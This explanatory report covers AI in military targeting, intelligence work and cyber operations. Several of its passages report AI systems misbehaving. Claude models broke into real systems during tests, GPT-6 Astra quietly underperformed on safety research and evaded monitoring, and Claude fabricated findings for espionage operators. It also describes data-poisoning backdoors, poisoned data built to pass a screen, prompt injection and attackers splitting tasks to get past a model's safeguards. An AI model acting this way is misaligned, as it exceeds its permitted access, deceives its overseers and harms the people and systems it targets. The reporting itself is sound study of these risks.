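The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the deadly strike on an Iranian school, which could settle much of this. Hegseth announced the inquiry in March and said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force its release. The Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike by 22 November, after the elections, according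 to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report drawing on The Atlantic.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that it could make the approval of targets "a mere formality". Researchers have often measured this tendency, but seldom in soldiers.

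The largest experiment with a military theme is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received suggestions from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

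A short introduction to AI might therefore make an officer more credulous. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign anyone to training, so their result is not evidence of what a course would do. Their participants were also members of the public, identifying planes in a survey with no lives at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes a simulated drone mission in which participants had to decide from brief glimpses whether people were enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final choices were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Participants had no good way to check the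 robot's advice. An analyst with a database and a phone has more ways to check, at least if there is time to use them.

Professional experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The radiologists could all see the scans, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions.

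Language models have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half saw language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. This group scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the doctors whose advice was error-free. The study was small, but the participants had both medical expertise and some training in using AI.

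Wrong advice was common in the last three experiments. In real targeting it should be rare, and rare errors may be harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for targeting, a more accurate system will make fewer errors, but its users will miss a larger share of them.

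Automation bias has killed people in war before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted in a 2005 summary that the Army had trained the Patriot's operators to trust its software. That case was simpler than Minab because the Patriot system itself had misidentified the aircraft as missiles.

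### What the catch rate does: an illustration

Some invented numbers show why the quality of review matters so much. They are not estimates for the war in Iran.

Suppose 20 reviewers have 12 hours to check 1,000 proposed targets. If one person checks each target and nobody takes a break, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If 1 percent of the database entries are wrong, 10 wrong sites enter the review.

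- If the reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 2 wrong sites survive.
- If they are rushed or too trusting and catch 40 percent, 6 survive.

An independent second review that also catches 40 percent of the errors reaching it would cut the 6 wrong sites to 3.6 on average. But if the second team consults the same database as the first, it may catch none of them. Minab looks more like the second case, since no stage of review corrected the label.

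This suggests that a few minutes searching a different kind of source, such as business listings, could be more useful than another hour with the same one. Software could run that search for every target, which is the best argument for using more AI in review. The software would have to report when it found nothing useful, though, or reviewers would come to rely on it the way some staff relied on Maven.

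### How often do models guess?

A language model can also introduce its own errors. The most familiar is the hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. Hallucinations happen partly because a model can produce a fluent answer even when it lacks the information.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, which it calls the "hallucination rate". In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon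 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59 percent, the first gives wrong answers to about 24 of the remaining 40 and declines to answer about 16. At a rate of 4 percent, the second gives only about 2 wrong answers and declines the rest. An analyst could therefore trust the second model's answers much more, even though both got the same number right.

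The test applies only partly to military work. It requires models to recall facts, while a model inside Maven usually works from documents that staff have given it, which ought to reduce guessing. Those documents can still lack the relevant fact. If an officer asks what the building next to a barracks is for and no report mentions it, the useful answer is "unknown", but a model that tends to guess may give a more definite one. A low rate of guessing would not have prevented the Minab strike, however, because a faithful summary of the database would have described the school as a Guard facility.

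The model versions and settings the military uses also aren't public, so outsiders can't look up the right figure. The Pentagon has published little of its own testing. In January 2025 it announced the results of a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The testers reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Without the number of attempts, that count doesn't give an error rate, and military medicine is very different from targeting.

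### Models that act otherwise than intended

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it takes actions. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the setup was misconfigured and still connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

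In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem isn't limited to Claude.

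People made the first mistake here, by leaving the connection open and telling the models something false, and armed forces could easily do the same. They rehearse constantly, often on the software they use in operations, and an agent that has been told it is in an exercise might act on a live network. The danger is greatest in cyber operations, where the agent's actions are themselves the attack. It is smaller in a system such as Maven, as long as the model can make recommendations but has no means of sending orders. The incidents are therefore a strong reason to limit what a military agent can reach, whether or not it has been told it is in an exercise.

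In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI compared its performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as AI capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

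The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, but did not find the exact cause.

Military tasks could also raise ethical doubts, and OpenAI's models have replaced Claude in Maven. If a model refuses to help with a strike plan, the officer knows and can turn to something else, but if it quietly does a poor job, the officer may never find out. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the research tasks. This matters to any military customer that asks for fewer refusals, because removing them doesn't necessarily remove the doubts behind them.

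Still, nobody has published evidence of such a gap on military work. The finding concerns one model and one kind of research, and versions for classified users may behave differently because they can have different training. A tester could repeat the experiment fairly easily by giving a model the same planning problem twice, once as disaster relief and once as an air campaign, and comparing the results.

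### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also make a model misbehave. In data poisoning, the attacker slips material into the text the model learns from. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

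Planting a backdoor in a model can take surprisingly few poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 were enough for every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. But the largest model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is far fewer than a frontier model has. The backdoor in the main experiments also only made the models produce gibberish, and training a model to mislead an analyst subtly could be harder.

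Two studies from late 2026 suggest that screening training data is an unreliable defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough practice attempts against the screen, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a backdoor in small models when mixed with clean, contrasting data. A check that examines each batch separately could miss this.

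Someone could tamper with a military model in several ways. Much of the training text comes from the web, where anyone, including a foreign government, can publish pages. Later training on classified material is better protected, but an insider or a careless contractor could still contaminate it. The supplier has the most access, and whether a developer might manipulate its own model became an issue in the litigation between Anthropic and the government. There is no public case of anyone poisoning a model in military use, though a well-made backdoor would be hard to find.

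The trigger may be the easiest part for an enemy to supply. Intelligence systems process what adversaries write and say, so a phrase in a radio message or a captured document could reach the model without anyone breaking into the network. An enemy could also plant false reports for the model to summarise, without tampering with the model itself. Armies practised this kind of deception long before computers, and the defence is still to check a report against an independent source.

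## What can frontier AI change in intelligence work?

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their staff can read, and language models greatly reduce the work of reading it. So far the agencies use them mainly to translate, sort, search and summarise material they already hold. Officials also describe AI that decides what to collect or works beside analysts as a colleague, but mostly as a future possibility.

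The public evidence comes largely from three American agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery and maps.

### Setting questions and collecting

Models seem to have changed collection planning less than any other stage of intelligence work. If a president asks whether a country is preparing a missile test, staff have to work out what the agency already knows, what is missing, and which satellite, human source or intercept could supply it. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, thinks AI could one day find such gaps by itself and propose new ways to fill them, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*. At the NGA, people still do this work. Its deputy director, Brett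 Markham (2026), told Congress in March that agency experts and military partners sit side by side to decide which satellites photograph what.

A model could be useful here even if many of its proposals were poor, since a person can reject the bad ones before anybody moves a satellite. A gap the model overlooks is more worrying, especially if staff also rely on it to summarise what the agency knows.

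### Translation, transcription and imagery

Intelligence agencies used machines to process intelligence long before language models. In 2009 the NSA had a tool in Baghdad designed to index a million voice recordings a day, according to Security Affairs' *RHINEHART, VoiceRT, how NSA converted spoken words into text*. An internal newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* lists machine translation for more than 70 languages and software that checked whether a speaker had provided good information before. The NSA's language programme now covers more than 90 languages and lets analysts concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

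The kind of search that a language model allows matters more than the extra languages. A keyword search won't find two men who say "wedding" when they mean an attack. An analyst can ask a language model for conversations about a wedding that don't make sense if the wedding is real. The search will also return some innocent families whose wedding plans are disorganized.

It is hard to tell how far the NSA has got in using AI for intelligence work. More than 7,000 of its analysts were using generative AI tools in pilot projects by mid-2024, according to Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says* (2024), but those tools also served cybersecurity and office work. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that in September 2026 David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency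 was still "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". He expected AI to speed up work that takes days or weeks.

The NGA's Markham said that automated tools, which spot changes and patterns in imagery, do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. Military commands told the agency that its version of Maven had cut the time needed to detect objects by as much as 80 percent "in some cases". Both figures mostly reflect computer vision rather than language models.

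The agency may need those gains just to keep up. Its director, Michele Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress that the volume of data it takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The NGA has about 14,500 staff, according to Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). If that number stays level, the amount of data per employee will also more than triple.

### Searching, drafting and reporting

The best-documented language model tool in American intelligence is Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source material, meaning information that is public or for sale. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. Osiris writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask follow-up questions through a chatbot.

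Soong said the CIA has since put language models into analysts' daily work, along with a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the analyst's question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The analyst can check the answer against the original documents. If the search misses the one report that contradicts the others, the model's answer probably won't reflect it.

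The model also can't use records that the software can't reach. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, John Ratcliffe (2026) described an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and make it easier to find. The Defense Intelligence Agency was on a 90-day sprint to build an AI platform, with a gateway called ChatDIA, according to the defence technology association AFCEA.

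In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said he wants AI "coworkers" that draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Soong thinks AI could also challenge analysts by pointing out blind spots and suggesting hypotheses they haven't considered.

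The CIA has reportedly spent two years working on a chatbot that lets analysts talk to simulated foreign leaders, which Nover describes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* Talking to a simulated president might alert an analyst to a reaction they had overlooked. But the agency most wants to know a leader's hidden intentions, and a simulation built from speeches and reports is likely to be weakest at revealing them.

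Ellis also said that in 2025 the CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), nobody was involved in writing it. These accounts don't give the report's subject or say whether its readers thought it was good.

The CIA may not have been first. By June 2025 the NGA was already sending out products that no person had touched, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Readers can tell from the label whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, wanted commanders and the president to know this so they could ask further questions.

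### Why cheap reading matters for surveillance

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), an essay from security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, distinguishes surveillance from spying. Surveillance records where you went and whom you met, while spying records what you said. Phones and credit cards made it easy to surveil almost everyone. Spying still required someone to listen or read, so an agency that had stored a million people's messages had to choose whose to open. The shortage of readers gave everyone else some protection, whatever the law allowed.

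A rough calculation shows how much the price has changed. Suppose that each of a million people writes 600 words of messages a day.

- A person reading 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for each writer, or about 41,700 hours for all of them. That is a full day's work for roughly 5,200 people, more than a third of the NGA's staff.
- For a model, 600 million words come to about 800 million tokens. Agat Software's *AI Cost Estimate* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. Reading everything would cost $200, and writing a 50-token note on each person would cost another $100.

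The total is $300 a day. GPT-5 mini is small and no longer new, but a model twenty times as expensive would still cost only $6,000 a day. These figures use commercial list prices and leave out the cost of secure hardware, storage and obtaining the messages. Even if the real cost were many times higher, reading messages would no longer limit how many people an agency can watch.

When an intelligence agency uses a model to screen people, checking the model's flags might be the bottleneck. Suppose the model screens a million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of everybody else. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. At half an hour per flag, checking them all would occupy about 630 analysts for a day. The agency would still need far fewer people than it would without the model, but it would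 be investigating thousands of innocent people who would otherwise never have come to its attention.

An agency could also skip the checks. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. The person flagged could get a visit from the police or be put on a watchlist, which is almost impossible to challenge.

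### Linking records about one person

Location records are different because ordinary software could already process them cheaply. Tools such as Palantir's Gotham combined location, financial and other data to show a person's routines and contacts. They typically linked two datasets through a detail that appeared in both, such as a name or telephone number.

Language models can often link a person's records without a shared identifier. Just Security cites studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles by what people wrote and how they wrote it, and re-identified some participants in anonymized interviews. Models can also infer a writer's income, age and location, according to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026). They can identify a writer's native language too, which most people could not do even with unlimited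 time.

An analyst can also start with a trait and search for everyone who has it. This could help find weapons engineers, but it could equally produce a list of people likely to attend a protest, the use Just Security warns about.

Much of the data is already for sale. In 2020 the technology site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* says that programmes aimed at foreigners also gather Americans' messages in bulk.

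The agencies have not said whether they run language models over whole populations in this way. The evidence shows that they have the data and the models, which is a reason for strict rules but not proof of abuse. People may also change their behaviour without knowing whether anyone is monitoring them. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) warns of such chilling effects on democracy and social progress.

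### How good is the analysis?

American intelligence agencies grade their analysts' work against nine standards set out in a directive, ICD 203. The standards include proper sourcing, consideration of alternatives and accurate judgments. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) describes the standards and adapts them to AI systems. Public tests of AI cover only parts of these standards.

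The most worrying result comes from *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which tested 14 frontier models on data analysis, first under neutral conditions and then while pushing them towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure. An official who asks how the evidence shows that a factory makes weapons might therefore get a different answer from one who asks what the factory makes. An agency that picks its model by accuracy alone could end up with one that is unusually easy to sway.

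*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that language models grouped and summarised documents well but struggled to speculate usefully about what might connect them. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about current models.

Research on cyber threats is closer to an agency's reporting, because companies also have to work out who is behind an attack and explain their reasoning. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test of models on three stages of that work. The models could produce structured drafts in the early stages, but none wrote reports on complex questions of attribution that analysts would accept.

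High scores elsewhere should be read with caution. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini, working within a system built for threat research, often averaged more than 4.5, apparently out of 5, for explaining the root causes of attacks. The grader was another language model, GPT-4o, which could judge clarity and coherence fairly well, but a clear and coherent report can still be wrong about the culprit.

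The survey also found no paper that measured whether people make better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence. The case for these tools therefore rests mainly on time saved, and most of the figures on time savings come from the agencies themselves.

### Confident errors, lost sources and shared mistakes

Intelligence analysts have to state how confident they are in their conclusions, and language models are poor at estimating how likely their own answers are to be correct. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated this probability by 20 to 60 percent. An analyst who copies a model's confidence level into a report will pass the error on to a reader who can't see where it came from.

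Sourcing is a related problem. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information comes from. That becomes harder when several AI systems work in sequence. Ewbank (2024) notes that Osiris summarises material that AI has already processed. If a translation system mistranslates the word for "exercise" as "operation", the summary may cite the right document for a claim it does not contain, and only someone who checks the original text will notice.

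Debora Pfaff, a researcher at National Intelligence University, worries about analysts who all rely on the same model. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff argues that generative AI can produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses and draw analysts towards the most common interpretation. If ten analysts reach the same view after consulting one model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who worked independently.

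Pfaff recommends using several models, and marking which parts of a product came from AI and which prompts produced them. The CIA already wants several suppliers, though the reason Ellis gave was to keep any one company from constraining the agency. Several models are better than one, but they are trained on much of the same text and so may share some mistakes. Analysts working without AI would provide a more independent check, as long as the agency still has people who can work that way. Pfaff fears that junior analysts will learn less if AI replaces some of their exchanges with mentors, and an NGA official has worried that employees' skills will atrophy.

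Adversaries can mislead an intelligence agency's language models by planting false reports. They can also hide instructions in a web page or captured file, telling any model that reads it to leave out a certain name or call a shipment harmless. Security researchers call this second method prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the document as one stream of text and doesn't always distinguish between them.

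Osiris is an obvious target for disinformation because it draws on material that anyone can publish. An adversary could use a language model to write a thousand posts in different styles about the same invented troop movement, and a summary might then describe them as many sources in agreement.

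## What can frontier AI change in cyber operations?

Frontier models can now carry out most of the steps in breaking into a computer network. They can also find the flaws that let attackers in, which gives defenders a chance to fix them first. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with people approving the main steps. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured test network with no human help, though nobody was defending it.

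### Where models can help

A break-in often starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the software should prevent. The attacker then needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. Intruders tend to start on an unimportant machine, so they look for passwords that will get them into more important ones. When they reach what they came for, they copy it or break it.

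Defenders look for the same flaws, ideally before anyone else does. They write a patch for each one, persuade everyone who uses the software to install it, and watch their networks for intruders. Exploits are useful to them too, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real. Models can speed up nearly all of this work. Installing patches may be the exception, since a hospital or a warship can't always restart its computers when a patch comes out.

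### A Chinese espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed public account of a state using a frontier model to run a cyber espionage campaign. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers' targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and they got into a handful of them.

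The operators chose a target, and software they had built split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, which copies of Claude carried out. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

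Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, which suggests that the group mainly saved labour and did not gain new techniques.

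Only Anthropic could see Claude's side of the operation, and it didn't explain in its report how it traced the group to the Chinese state. The company also used the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude. But it also admitted that spies had used its product successfully, which is bad publicity.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a similar, later case in which suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. This evidence is weaker, and it comes from a defence contractor that urges the United States to speed up its own AI hacking.

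### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it considered too good at hacking to release. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. In one case, the model combined four flaws into a single attack on a web browser, according to an Anthropic write-up that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some that might be less careful.

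Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software first. The launch partners it listed include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and it set aside $100 million in usage credits. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

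Those impressive counts don't show how much better Mythos was than earlier models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

On exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so there was clearly a jump, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

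The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The most useful test case is curl, heavily audited software for moving data across the internet. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

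Epoch concludes that Mythos's practical advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and more accurately identifies which flaws matter, which would still save people a lot of time. Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users had to direct the models and check their results.

### The British test of December 2026

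The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 14 hours. The online summary *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* reports that the best model in February 2026 completed about 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

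AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had to take control of the research section of a fictional company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

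Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responding to intrusions.
- A standard set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
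- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The lack of defenders and the attacker's head start probably matter most. A real security team would have had 15 hours to notice the median attack, and an outside attacker would first have to gain the access that the test provided. The lack of safeguards matters less for judging what governments could do, because a state might obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse. AISI also thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

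A separate test by the security company Irregular shows limits remain. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the AISI result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many companies are easier targets than Zero Energy was.

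### Which agencies have these models?

The NSA, which conducts cyber operations abroad and protects American secrets, got early access to Mythos. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the model, two months after the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, moved to cut Anthropic off. The agency was reportedly using it to scan its own systems for flaws, according to eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic's Mythos AI Despite 'Supply Chain Risk' Designation*. Two days after the first Axios report, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American government networks and infrastructure, had no access.

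In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. According to TechSpot's summary, it isn't clear whether the engineers help with live operations, or whether the NSA has used the model in an active campaign at all. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, and some headlines presented this remark as a report of attacks on those countries. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

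Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. The official's account doesn't cover how many systems the testers broke into or how much access they started with.

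US Cyber Command, which handles the military's hacking and network defence, has the same chief as the NSA. In spring 2026 the two set up a task force to put models from several developers on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Cyber Command's request for its main AI programme rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget papers cited in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the Army's cyber command has "mapped out" an entire network-protection team of AI agents.

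Among American allies, Britain has the best-documented access to the models, through AISI's tests. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy. Little is publicly known about whether allied agencies use the models for their own hacking.

### A "separate national security moment"

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos a "separate national security moment", according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026).

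Michael's reason, quoted in Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*, was that "we have to make sure that our networks are hardened up". The dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude. Mythos raised a different problem, which the Pentagon would face even if it never bought anything from Anthropic again. Government networks run much of the same software as everyone else's, and anyone with a model like Mythos could search that software for ways in.

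This position is coherent as long as the NSA uses Mythos only to test networks, because a tester can use a tool without making other systems depend on it. Offensive use, if the Financial Times is right about it, is much harder to reconcile with calling the supplier a threat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the NSA's supply was exempt from the ban. An exemption permits the use but doesn't resolve the inconsistency. In October, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic products, without mentioning the NSA separately, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

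### Does attack or defence gain more?

People who expect defenders to gain more than attackers assume that defenders will get the best models first and act on what they find. A software maker can search its own code before publishing it, while an outsider often has to work without the source code. The curl result offers some support, because it suggests that a program can run low on flaws that current models can find. Defenders also control the network an intruder has to cross. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*, Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official, pointed out that an attacker still has to get in first, which makes strong identity checks valuable.

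The pessimists mostly worry about the time between a patch's release and its installation. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old software with the new. If a model can quickly turn that information into an exploit, everyone who hasn't installed the patch is in danger.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 organisations use a program, and half of those still exposed install the patch each week. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, about 50 organisations are still exposed when it is ready. If a model cuts that time to one day, about 900 are still exposed. To bring that down to about 60, half of the remaining organisations would have to install the patch every six hours. This is why the NCSC now advises patching within hours rather than days, and why Epoch expects that wide access to Mythos-level models would require much faster patching.

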